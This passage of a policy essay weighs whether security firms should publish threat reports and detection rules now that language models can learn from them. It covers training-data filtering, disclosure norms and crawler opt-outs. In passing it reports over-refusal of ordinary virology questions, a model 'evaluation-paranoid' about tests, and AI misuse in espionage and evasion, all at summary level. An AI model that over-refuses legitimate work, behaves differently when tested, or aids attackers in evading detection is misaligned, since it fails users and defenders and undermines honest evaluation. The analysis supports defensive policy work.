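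Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge from a model without noticeably harming its knowledge of biology, even though those fields also overlap, which gives some reason for optimism. Knowledge of detection may be easier to separate from programming than knowledge of exploits is. Most programmers never read a Sigma rule, and the main collections of detection rules can be identified by name and web address, so a developer could leave them out without a classifier. Copies and discussions elsewhere on the web would be harder to find.

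Leaving out detection rules, though, would remove training data on how defenders catch attackers while keeping the threat reports that describe how attackers work. Training on the Sigma collection, which this filter would remove, made Davaslioglu and Kompella's small model much better at writing detection rules. An attacker could also do without published rules, as the Russian espionage group apparently did when its AI agents tested malware directly against security products.

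### Attackers who supply the report

Filtering also does little against attackers who can supply a report themselves. In the invented example near the start, even a perfect filter would lower the average success rate by only 4.6 points, and by 2 points for an attacker who already had the report.

This argument depends on a filtered model understanding a supplied report about as well as an unfiltered one. That may not be true in security, where reports are hard to understand without a lot of background knowledge. A model that has read almost nothing about networks and intrusions could find the facts in a report but fail to see how to use them. O'Brien and colleagues tested supplied information only on biology questions, which are easier for a model than planning an intrusion. If background knowledge matters this much, filtering would help more than the example suggests, as long as it removed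 the background as well as the reports.

Removing that background would hurt defenders too, unless supplying the model with reports makes up for it. Attackers can also supply reports, so in that case filtering would change little for either side. If supplied reports don't make up for the filter, both sides lose, and defenders may lose more because an attacker chooses the target and the method and knows what to look up, whereas a defender often starts with unexplained activity in the logs. In July, Hugging Face could not have known which report to supply, because it did not yet know who the attacker was.

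Unlike safeguards that screen requests, filtering also works on an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately. The attacker at least has to find documents or fine-tune the model, which takes some skill. That might make a novice give up, but probably not an experienced group.

### Developers who don't filter

Uplift depends on attackers' best alternative, so the benefit of filtering depends on what other developers do. If two equally capable models are available and only one developer filters, attackers can use the other model. Filtering then makes the first model less useful to defenders without making attackers any worse off.

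Filtering can still help if the developer is ahead of its rivals. Suppose attackers would succeed 40 times in 100 with its new model unfiltered, 28 times with it filtered, and 25 times with the best unfiltered rival. Filtering lowers the attackers' best result from 40 to 28, but this benefit disappears once the rival model reaches 40. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, so filtering by a leading developer might protect defenders for a while, but not permanently.

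However, filtering adds least to the leading closed models, which already have other safeguards, and would add most to open-weight models, whose users can remove such safeguards. Defenders such as Hugging Face also fall back on open-weight models when commercial safeguards block their work. If developers filtered security knowledge out of these models, those defenders would lose it too, and they would have fewer alternatives.

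Roland and colleagues suggest a partial solution in which a developer trains one model with a security module, deletes the module before publishing the weights, and offers the complete version only to approved defenders. This would not help an organization that needs to run the complete model on its own machines, unless the developer trusted it with the module.

### The case for teaching models offense

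Some of the evidence favors teaching models more about attacks, as long as they also learn when to refuse. Besides making a model more useful to defenders, this knowledge may help it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues tested this by varying the share of hazardous biology questions for which the model learned the correct answer, from 30 to 100 percent. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively (a correlation of 0.54). After Token Inoculation, the model refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 97 after standard refusal training.

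Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical requests better than an unfiltered model did, although earlier studies of toxic language had suggested that models need to see bad material to respond to it properly. The two findings may be compatible. Recognizing that a request is about medicine takes little medical knowledge, but deciding which of two similar virology questions is dangerous may take a lot. Security safeguards face the second kind of problem because attackers and defenders can ask the same question, and even a model with perfect knowledge can't always tell which of them is asking.

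The argument for teaching offense is strongest for a closed model with good monitoring and a way to verify that users are defenders. It is weaker for an open-weight model, because anyone can train away the model's refusals and keep the knowledge. The argument also doesn't justify training on every kind of text. A model may need to know how intrusions work to help investigate one, but no experiment has shown that it needs a complete set of one product's detection rules.

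### Who decides what a model may know?

Filtering also raises a worry about censorship, because a few companies would decide which lawful, published information their models may learn. A broad filter can remove much more than its purpose requires. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* flagged about one document in twelve. The "cybersecurity" label in the GRAM experiment covered papers on operating systems and networking, subjects many people study for reasons unrelated to attacks.

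People may also not notice what a model is missing. A user who is refused at least knows that the model won't help, but a model that lacks the knowledge may give a wrong answer. Rathi and Radford's models with token filtering still responded to medical questions, but they were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. A small business that asked a filtered model how to spot an intrusion could get equally poor advice and have no reason to doubt it.

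Filtering a report out of training data does not remove it from the web, so anyone can still read it or give it to a model. There is also no neutral corpus that contains everything. Developers already discard text they consider low-quality, and FineWeb's language filter probably removes many vulnerability descriptions by accident, though few users know about it.

The censorship worry is therefore partly about disclosure. Anthropic says it used "deduplication and classification" to clean the training data of its newest models, but its public summaries don't list the topics it removed. A developer could publish the categories it filters and the filter's error rates without releasing the keyword list, and could test whether the filter makes the model worse at defensive work. Security companies could then see what happens to the reports they publish. At present, they can influence what a model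 learns from their work mainly by deciding what to publish and who can read it.

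## What should publishers hold back, delay or share privately?

Security companies already hold a lot back. They give some findings only to paying customers, some to partners in the same industry, and some to the maker of a flawed product before anyone else. But they developed the last and best-known of these practices for software flaws that the maker can patch, and nobody can patch a method of attack in the same way.

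### The existing rules

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way to handle a software flaw. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the maker, and the two agree on a publication date, often about 90 days later. The researcher publishes the details after the maker releases a patch. If the maker does nothing, the researcher may publish at the deadline anyway, which gives the maker a reason to hurry.

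Coordinated disclosure works for software flaws because one company can fix the flaw for everyone who installs the patch. Attack methods often use functions that administrators also need, so no company can remove them without breaking ordinary work. Defenders can only watch for the method, and each organization has to set up its own monitoring. The problem is never fixed on a particular day, so there is no obvious day to publish. A gap in what one security product detects is an exception, because the product's maker can close it with an update, and coordinated disclosure fits it almost unchanged.

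The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) governs who may see a document. It dates from 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*, and FIRST, an international association of security response teams, took the lead in standardizing it in 2015. The current version, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, has four labels, one with a stricter variant.

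| Label | Who may see the document |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organization and its clients, if they need to know |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organization only, if they need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels depend on trust. FIRST did not design them to handle licensing or encryption, and a recipient who wants to share a document more widely than its label allows has to ask the source. The standard doesn't mention language models, but an analyst who pastes a TLP:AMBER+STRICT report into a commercial chatbot sends it to another company, which arguably breaks the rule. The source may add its own restrictions, such as allowing recipients to use a report only with models they run themselves.

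Much restricted sharing happens in groups such as Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), whose members usually work in the same industry. Vasan and colleagues describe how one incident can produce both a public report and a machine-readable file for trusted partners. Before sharing anything, analysts remove details that identify the victim, and 17 of the 18 practitioners in the survey named exposing private information as a difficulty. Helping attackers was not among the four recurring difficulties, although the multiple-choice questions may not have included it as an option. Analysts therefore already edit reports before sharing them, but mainly to protect victims.

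Other companies sell detailed reports to subscribers. The price keeps out casual readers, but Conti obtained a security product through a third party and could probably have obtained a subscription too.

USENIX Security, a large academic conference, asks authors to discuss the ethics of their work and expects them to share their code and data unless they can justify withholding them. These demands can conflict for a paper on detection. The rules don't apply to company blogs, where many threat reports appear.

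### Four ways to release a write-up

Suppose a company has finished a detailed report that describes an attack, lists indicators of compromise, and provides detection rules with an explanation of how they work. The company could publish everything, delay parts of the report, share parts only privately, or publish the rules without the explanation.

Full publication reaches the most defenders. It harms organizations that have not yet installed the rules when attackers reach them, and those that would have caught the attackers if the attackers had not read the report and adapted. Trend Micro's McArdle told Williams that detailed publication "probably still benefits defenders more than attackers". Tim Chase of Orca Security said that attackers will share information among themselves anyway, so withholding it would only keep defenders uninformed. Both men work for companies that sell security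 products, and neither offered a measurement.

A publisher can delay a report by first giving the detections to product makers, sharing groups or likely victims, and publishing later. The case of APT10 slightly supports this approach. A 2017 report coordinated with service providers interrupted the group's work, while the 2015 and 2016 reports barely did. But this is only one group, and the reports may have differed in other ways.

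Delaying a report leaves organizations that don't receive it early open to attacks they don't yet know how to spot. The length of the delay matters more for some parts of a report than for others. A file hash may be nearly useless within a week, as COLDRIVER's quick switch to new malware showed, while a description of behavior can stay useful for years. A publisher could therefore release the indicators immediately and explain the detections later, but attackers would still learn from the indicators that someone had found them.

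A delay does little about training. A model whose training data ends before publication won't contain the report, but its successor may.

The company could instead publish a summary that names the targets, the general method and the protective measures, and keep the rules and their known limits in a restricted annex. As long as the annex stays private, human readers, search tools and training crawlers can't reach it, whereas each of the other options leaves at least one of those routes open.

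McArdle warns that private sharing would create "a second-class tier of defenders", since the people who most need the information often have no partnership with a large security company. A small organization, such as a school with one computer technician, is unlikely to belong to a sharing group or pay for a private feed. Chase accepts limits on distribution for critical infrastructure, where programs for verified participants already exist, but prefers open reporting for everyone else. If the annex leaks, attackers may get the information while small organizations still lack it, because attackers have more reason than a busy technician to look for a leaked copy.

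Attackers lose little when publishers release rules without the reasoning behind them. Attackers can see from a rule what triggers it, and Davaslioglu and Kompella trained small models to explain rules, so an attacker can often reconstruct the explanation. The information withheld is mainly what the rule's author knows about its limits, such as which variations nobody has tested. Analysts need this knowledge to adapt the rule to different logs or to recognize false alarms. A large security team can rediscover much of it by testing, but a small one may switch off a rule that raises too many alerts.

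The detail most worth holding back from a detailed report is that a particular product missed a particular step, because attackers could hardly infer this from an ordinary report. Withholding it forever would be unfair to the product's customers, who need to know about the gap. The publisher can tell the product's maker first and publish the detail after the update, as with a software flaw.

### What AI companies leave out

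AI companies also publish threat reports about people who misuse their models, and they face a similar choice. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group. One critic objected that the report gave no indicators, code or network records that other defenders could use to investigate, yet described the approach well enough for a capable hacker to copy it.

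Anthropic's September 2026 report lists indicators for several cases. For one case, a network of deceptive dating apps, Anthropic published only the indicators that it thought the operators controlled and that would be useful to others. It gave Apple and Google the indicators specific to their app stores, along with details of how the apps got through review. The result was a public summary with a restricted annex for the two companies that could act on it. Small defenders lose little from this arrangement when only one or two companies can use the withheld details.

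In its case studies of possible biological misuse, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries and the specific biological agents and research techniques. It explains that the people involved are working scientists who could be harmed if they were identified. The case studies still name several viruses or families of viruses, so the withheld details are more specific than that.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) takes another approach by publishing totals. It matches the activity of the 832 banned accounts mentioned earlier to ATT&CK and anonymizes the results. Evasion was the most common tactic, found in 84.4 percent of the accounts. The totals are useful to defenders and to anyone studying AI misuse, but they give an attacker almost no usable information. They don't show how often the evasion succeeded, or whether Claude had learned anything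 relevant from threat reports. Anthropic also shares indicators and investigative findings with partners in government and industry.

OpenAI also publishes case studies and shares insights with partners "where appropriate" (Nimmo, 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*). An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), includes a table that briefly describes and categorizes each activity. In a case about fake job applicants, for example, one entry lists automated résumé writing as social engineering.

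### Testing a draft before publication

Flores and colleagues think security companies should keep publishing, but should consider during editing how a language model could misuse a report, and test how someone might exploit its detailed descriptions. They don't give a procedure or say what test result should stop a company from publishing.

The control missing from their experiment suggests a test. A publisher could ask a model to rebuild the malware with the full draft, with an edited draft and with no draft. If the model does equally well without the draft, removing details doesn't help. If it does much better with the full draft than with the edited one, the removed details matter, and the publisher can ask whether defenders need them. Testing for evasion would also require working detection software.

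A publisher who tests a draft only on a closed model could mistake a refusal for a safe draft, since most of the closed models in CyberDualEval refused every request for an exploit. An open-weight model would give a better idea of what an attacker could do, and running it in-house would keep the unpublished report private. But even a careful test covers only the models available at the time. Publication is permanent, and a later model may need less detail, as the repair attempts in Choi and colleagues' system already suggest.

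McArdle told Williams that, as a simpler check, publishers should ask whether readers really need the low-level details or whether the company has included them to show off its analysis. Evron and Raz made a similar complaint about malware analyses ten years ago. Where that complaint is justified, most defenders lose little if publishers cut the analysis. Other malware researchers lose more, because they use such details to check the findings and link attacks to each other.

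A model could also help cut details from reports. When Vasan and colleagues asked three models to remove a victim's details from incident reports, the models followed whichever goal the instructions put first, privacy or usefulness. With privacy first, they found nearly every identifying detail. They did not assess what would keep a report useful to its recipients. Removing details that help with evasion is probably harder, because a victim's name clearly identifies the victim, while a sentence about a detection can help both defenders and attackers.

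### Asking developers not to train on a page

A publisher who wants people to read a report but doesn't want models to train on it can ask AI developers to leave it out of their training data. The oldest way is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website wants automated visitors to avoid, though compliance is voluntary. The file can name particular crawlers. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot to collect training data and a different crawler for search, so a site can ask GPTBot to stay away and still allow the search crawler.

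Many sites make such requests. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7 percent of top sites refuse AI crawlers by name and another 27.2 percent refuse all bots. These figures cover websites in general, so they don't show what security companies do.

Most of the evidence on whether AI bots obey robots.txt comes from TollBit, which sells websites tools for monitoring bots and charging them, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26 percent of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share. Published accounts of its figure for the last quarter of 2025 differ, and Digiday gives it as 30 percent. These totals combine crawlers that collect training data with bots that fetch a page to answer a user's question, so they don't show how often training crawlers ignore robots.txt.

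PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) gives newer figures for fetching bots alone, from the first half of 2026. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. OpenAI does not regard this as a violation because, according to its documentation, robots.txt may not apply when a user's question prompts the visit. Perplexity takes the same position, and Google documents that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect it.

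A license is a more formal request, but it can't stop a developer from training on someone else's summary of a report, because copyright covers the report's wording and not its facts or methods. Works of the US government, including many official advisories, generally have no copyright in the United States. TLP labels don't provide the missing protection, because FIRST states that they were not designed for licensing terms, and even TLP:CLEAR documents remain subject to ordinary copyright rules.

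The third signal is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that an author puts in a document so that developers can find the document and exclude it from their training data. Researchers introduced the idea in 2022 to keep models from learning the answers to BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, reports that at least five models have since reproduced the BIG-bench string, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* adds that Gemini 3 Pro reproduces it reliably.

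A model that reproduces the canary string must have trained on text that contained it, but that text could have been a blog post about the tests, since such posts often include the string too. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary strings. It looks for the test questions themselves, and a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argues that this is stronger because it also catches copies without the string. The post's author would prefer developers to do both.

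A model's failure to reproduce a string is weak evidence that it was not trained on that string. Researchers also use the word "canary" for secrets planted in training data to measure memorization, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends heavily on the setup. Models that had seen a secret in their input during training could copy it when it was in their input again, but failed to recall it once it was removed, even after extensive repetition. A security company that put a unique string in one report therefore could not reliably check whether a developer had respected it.

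If all security companies used the same string, it would appear more often in training data and the check might work better. But the string would also help anyone who wanted to collect threat reports for training. Developers have a reason to keep test questions out of their training data, because leaked questions make test scores meaningless. They have less reason to leave out threat reports, which several of them have deliberately added.

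### Copies and live search

All these signals apply to a page or a particular text, but the information in a threat report spreads well beyond both. The original site's robots.txt has no effect on copies posted on other sites, and changing it doesn't affect snapshots already in a public web corpus. A canary string survives only if the person copying the text includes it, as Pimentel points out in a forum comment. A news summary contains neither the string nor the original wording.

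Even if every developer honors a request not to train on a report, the request does little against an attacker who can paste the report into a prompt or have a search tool fetch it. Filtering reports out of training data has the same limit.

Blocking search tools as well would mostly hurt defenders. OpenAI says sites that block its search crawler won't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, so an analyst who asks ChatGPT about an intrusion would be less likely to find the report. An attacker who has the address could still open the page in a browser. Security companies also publish partly to attract readers, and news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research cited by PPC Land.

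Enforcement is becoming stricter. Since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare, whose network handles more than 20 percent of web domains, has blocked training crawlers and live fetching agents by default from pages with ads on newly added sites. A security company's blog without ads would not be covered by default, but the company could turn the blocking on. Network blocking prevents visits that robots.txt only discourages, but it does not affect copies of the page, so a publisher who needs to be sure that a detail stays out of models has to leave it off the public web.

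### A publishing decision in invented numbers

Suppose a company must either publish its rule for detecting an attack method or share it only with a private group. Over the next year, attackers will use the method once against each of 1,000 organizations, all of which would miss it without the rule. The group includes 200 of these organizations, and half of them would install the rule. The rule catches 60 percent of attacks as long as attackers haven't read it, so private sharing would catch 100 × 0.6 = 60 attacks.

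If the company publishes the rule, the other 800 organizations can install it, but attackers can also read it, with or without a model's help, and the rule then catches a smaller share of attacks. The company doesn't know how many of the 800 would install the rule or how far its success rate would fall. The table shows how many attacks the rule would catch under different assumptions.

| Outsiders who install the published rule | Rule catches 30% | Rule catches 40% | Rule catches 50% |
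|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 46 | 58 |
| 10% | 54 | 72 | 90 |
| 25% | 90 | 120 | 150 |

Private sharing is better in every column if only 2 percent of outsiders install the rule, and publication is better in every column if 25 percent do. What attackers learn changes the decision only in the middle row. If the published rule catches 40 percent, publication is better once more than 6.25 percent of outsiders install it, since (100 + 800 × 0.0625) × 0.4 = 60.

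Language models could affect both unknowns. If they helped attackers enough to lower the catch rate from 50 to 40 percent, the number of attacks caught through publication in the middle row would fall from 90 to 72, which is still more than 60. If they also helped small organizations adapt the rule, so that 25 percent installed it instead of 10 percent, the number would rise to 120.

The risk of a leak weakens the case for private sharing. Suppose there is an even chance that the rule leaks to attackers right away and then catches 40 percent. Private sharing would catch 60 attacks if the rule stayed secret and 40 if it leaked, or 50 on average. Publication would match that average if only about 3 percent of outsiders installed the rule.

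The company could also share the rule privately for three months and then publish it. If attacks are spread evenly over the year, 10 percent of outsiders install the rule and its catch rate after publication is 40 percent, it would catch 15 attacks in the first three months and 54 in the rest of the year. That total of 69 is slightly lower than the 72 caught by publishing immediately. But if product makers use the three months to build the rule into software that small organizations already have, and 25 percent of outsiders end up with it, the total rises to 105. Immediate publication would have caught 108 if the makers had needed the same three months after reading a public report, so the delay is worthwhile only if they would have acted more slowly in that case.

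With these numbers, the decision depends mostly on how many organizations outside the group would install the rule. Some security companies could measure this, because their products report which rules customers have switched on. They could compare how many customers switched on published rules and privately shared ones, and release the totals without revealing anything about the rules.
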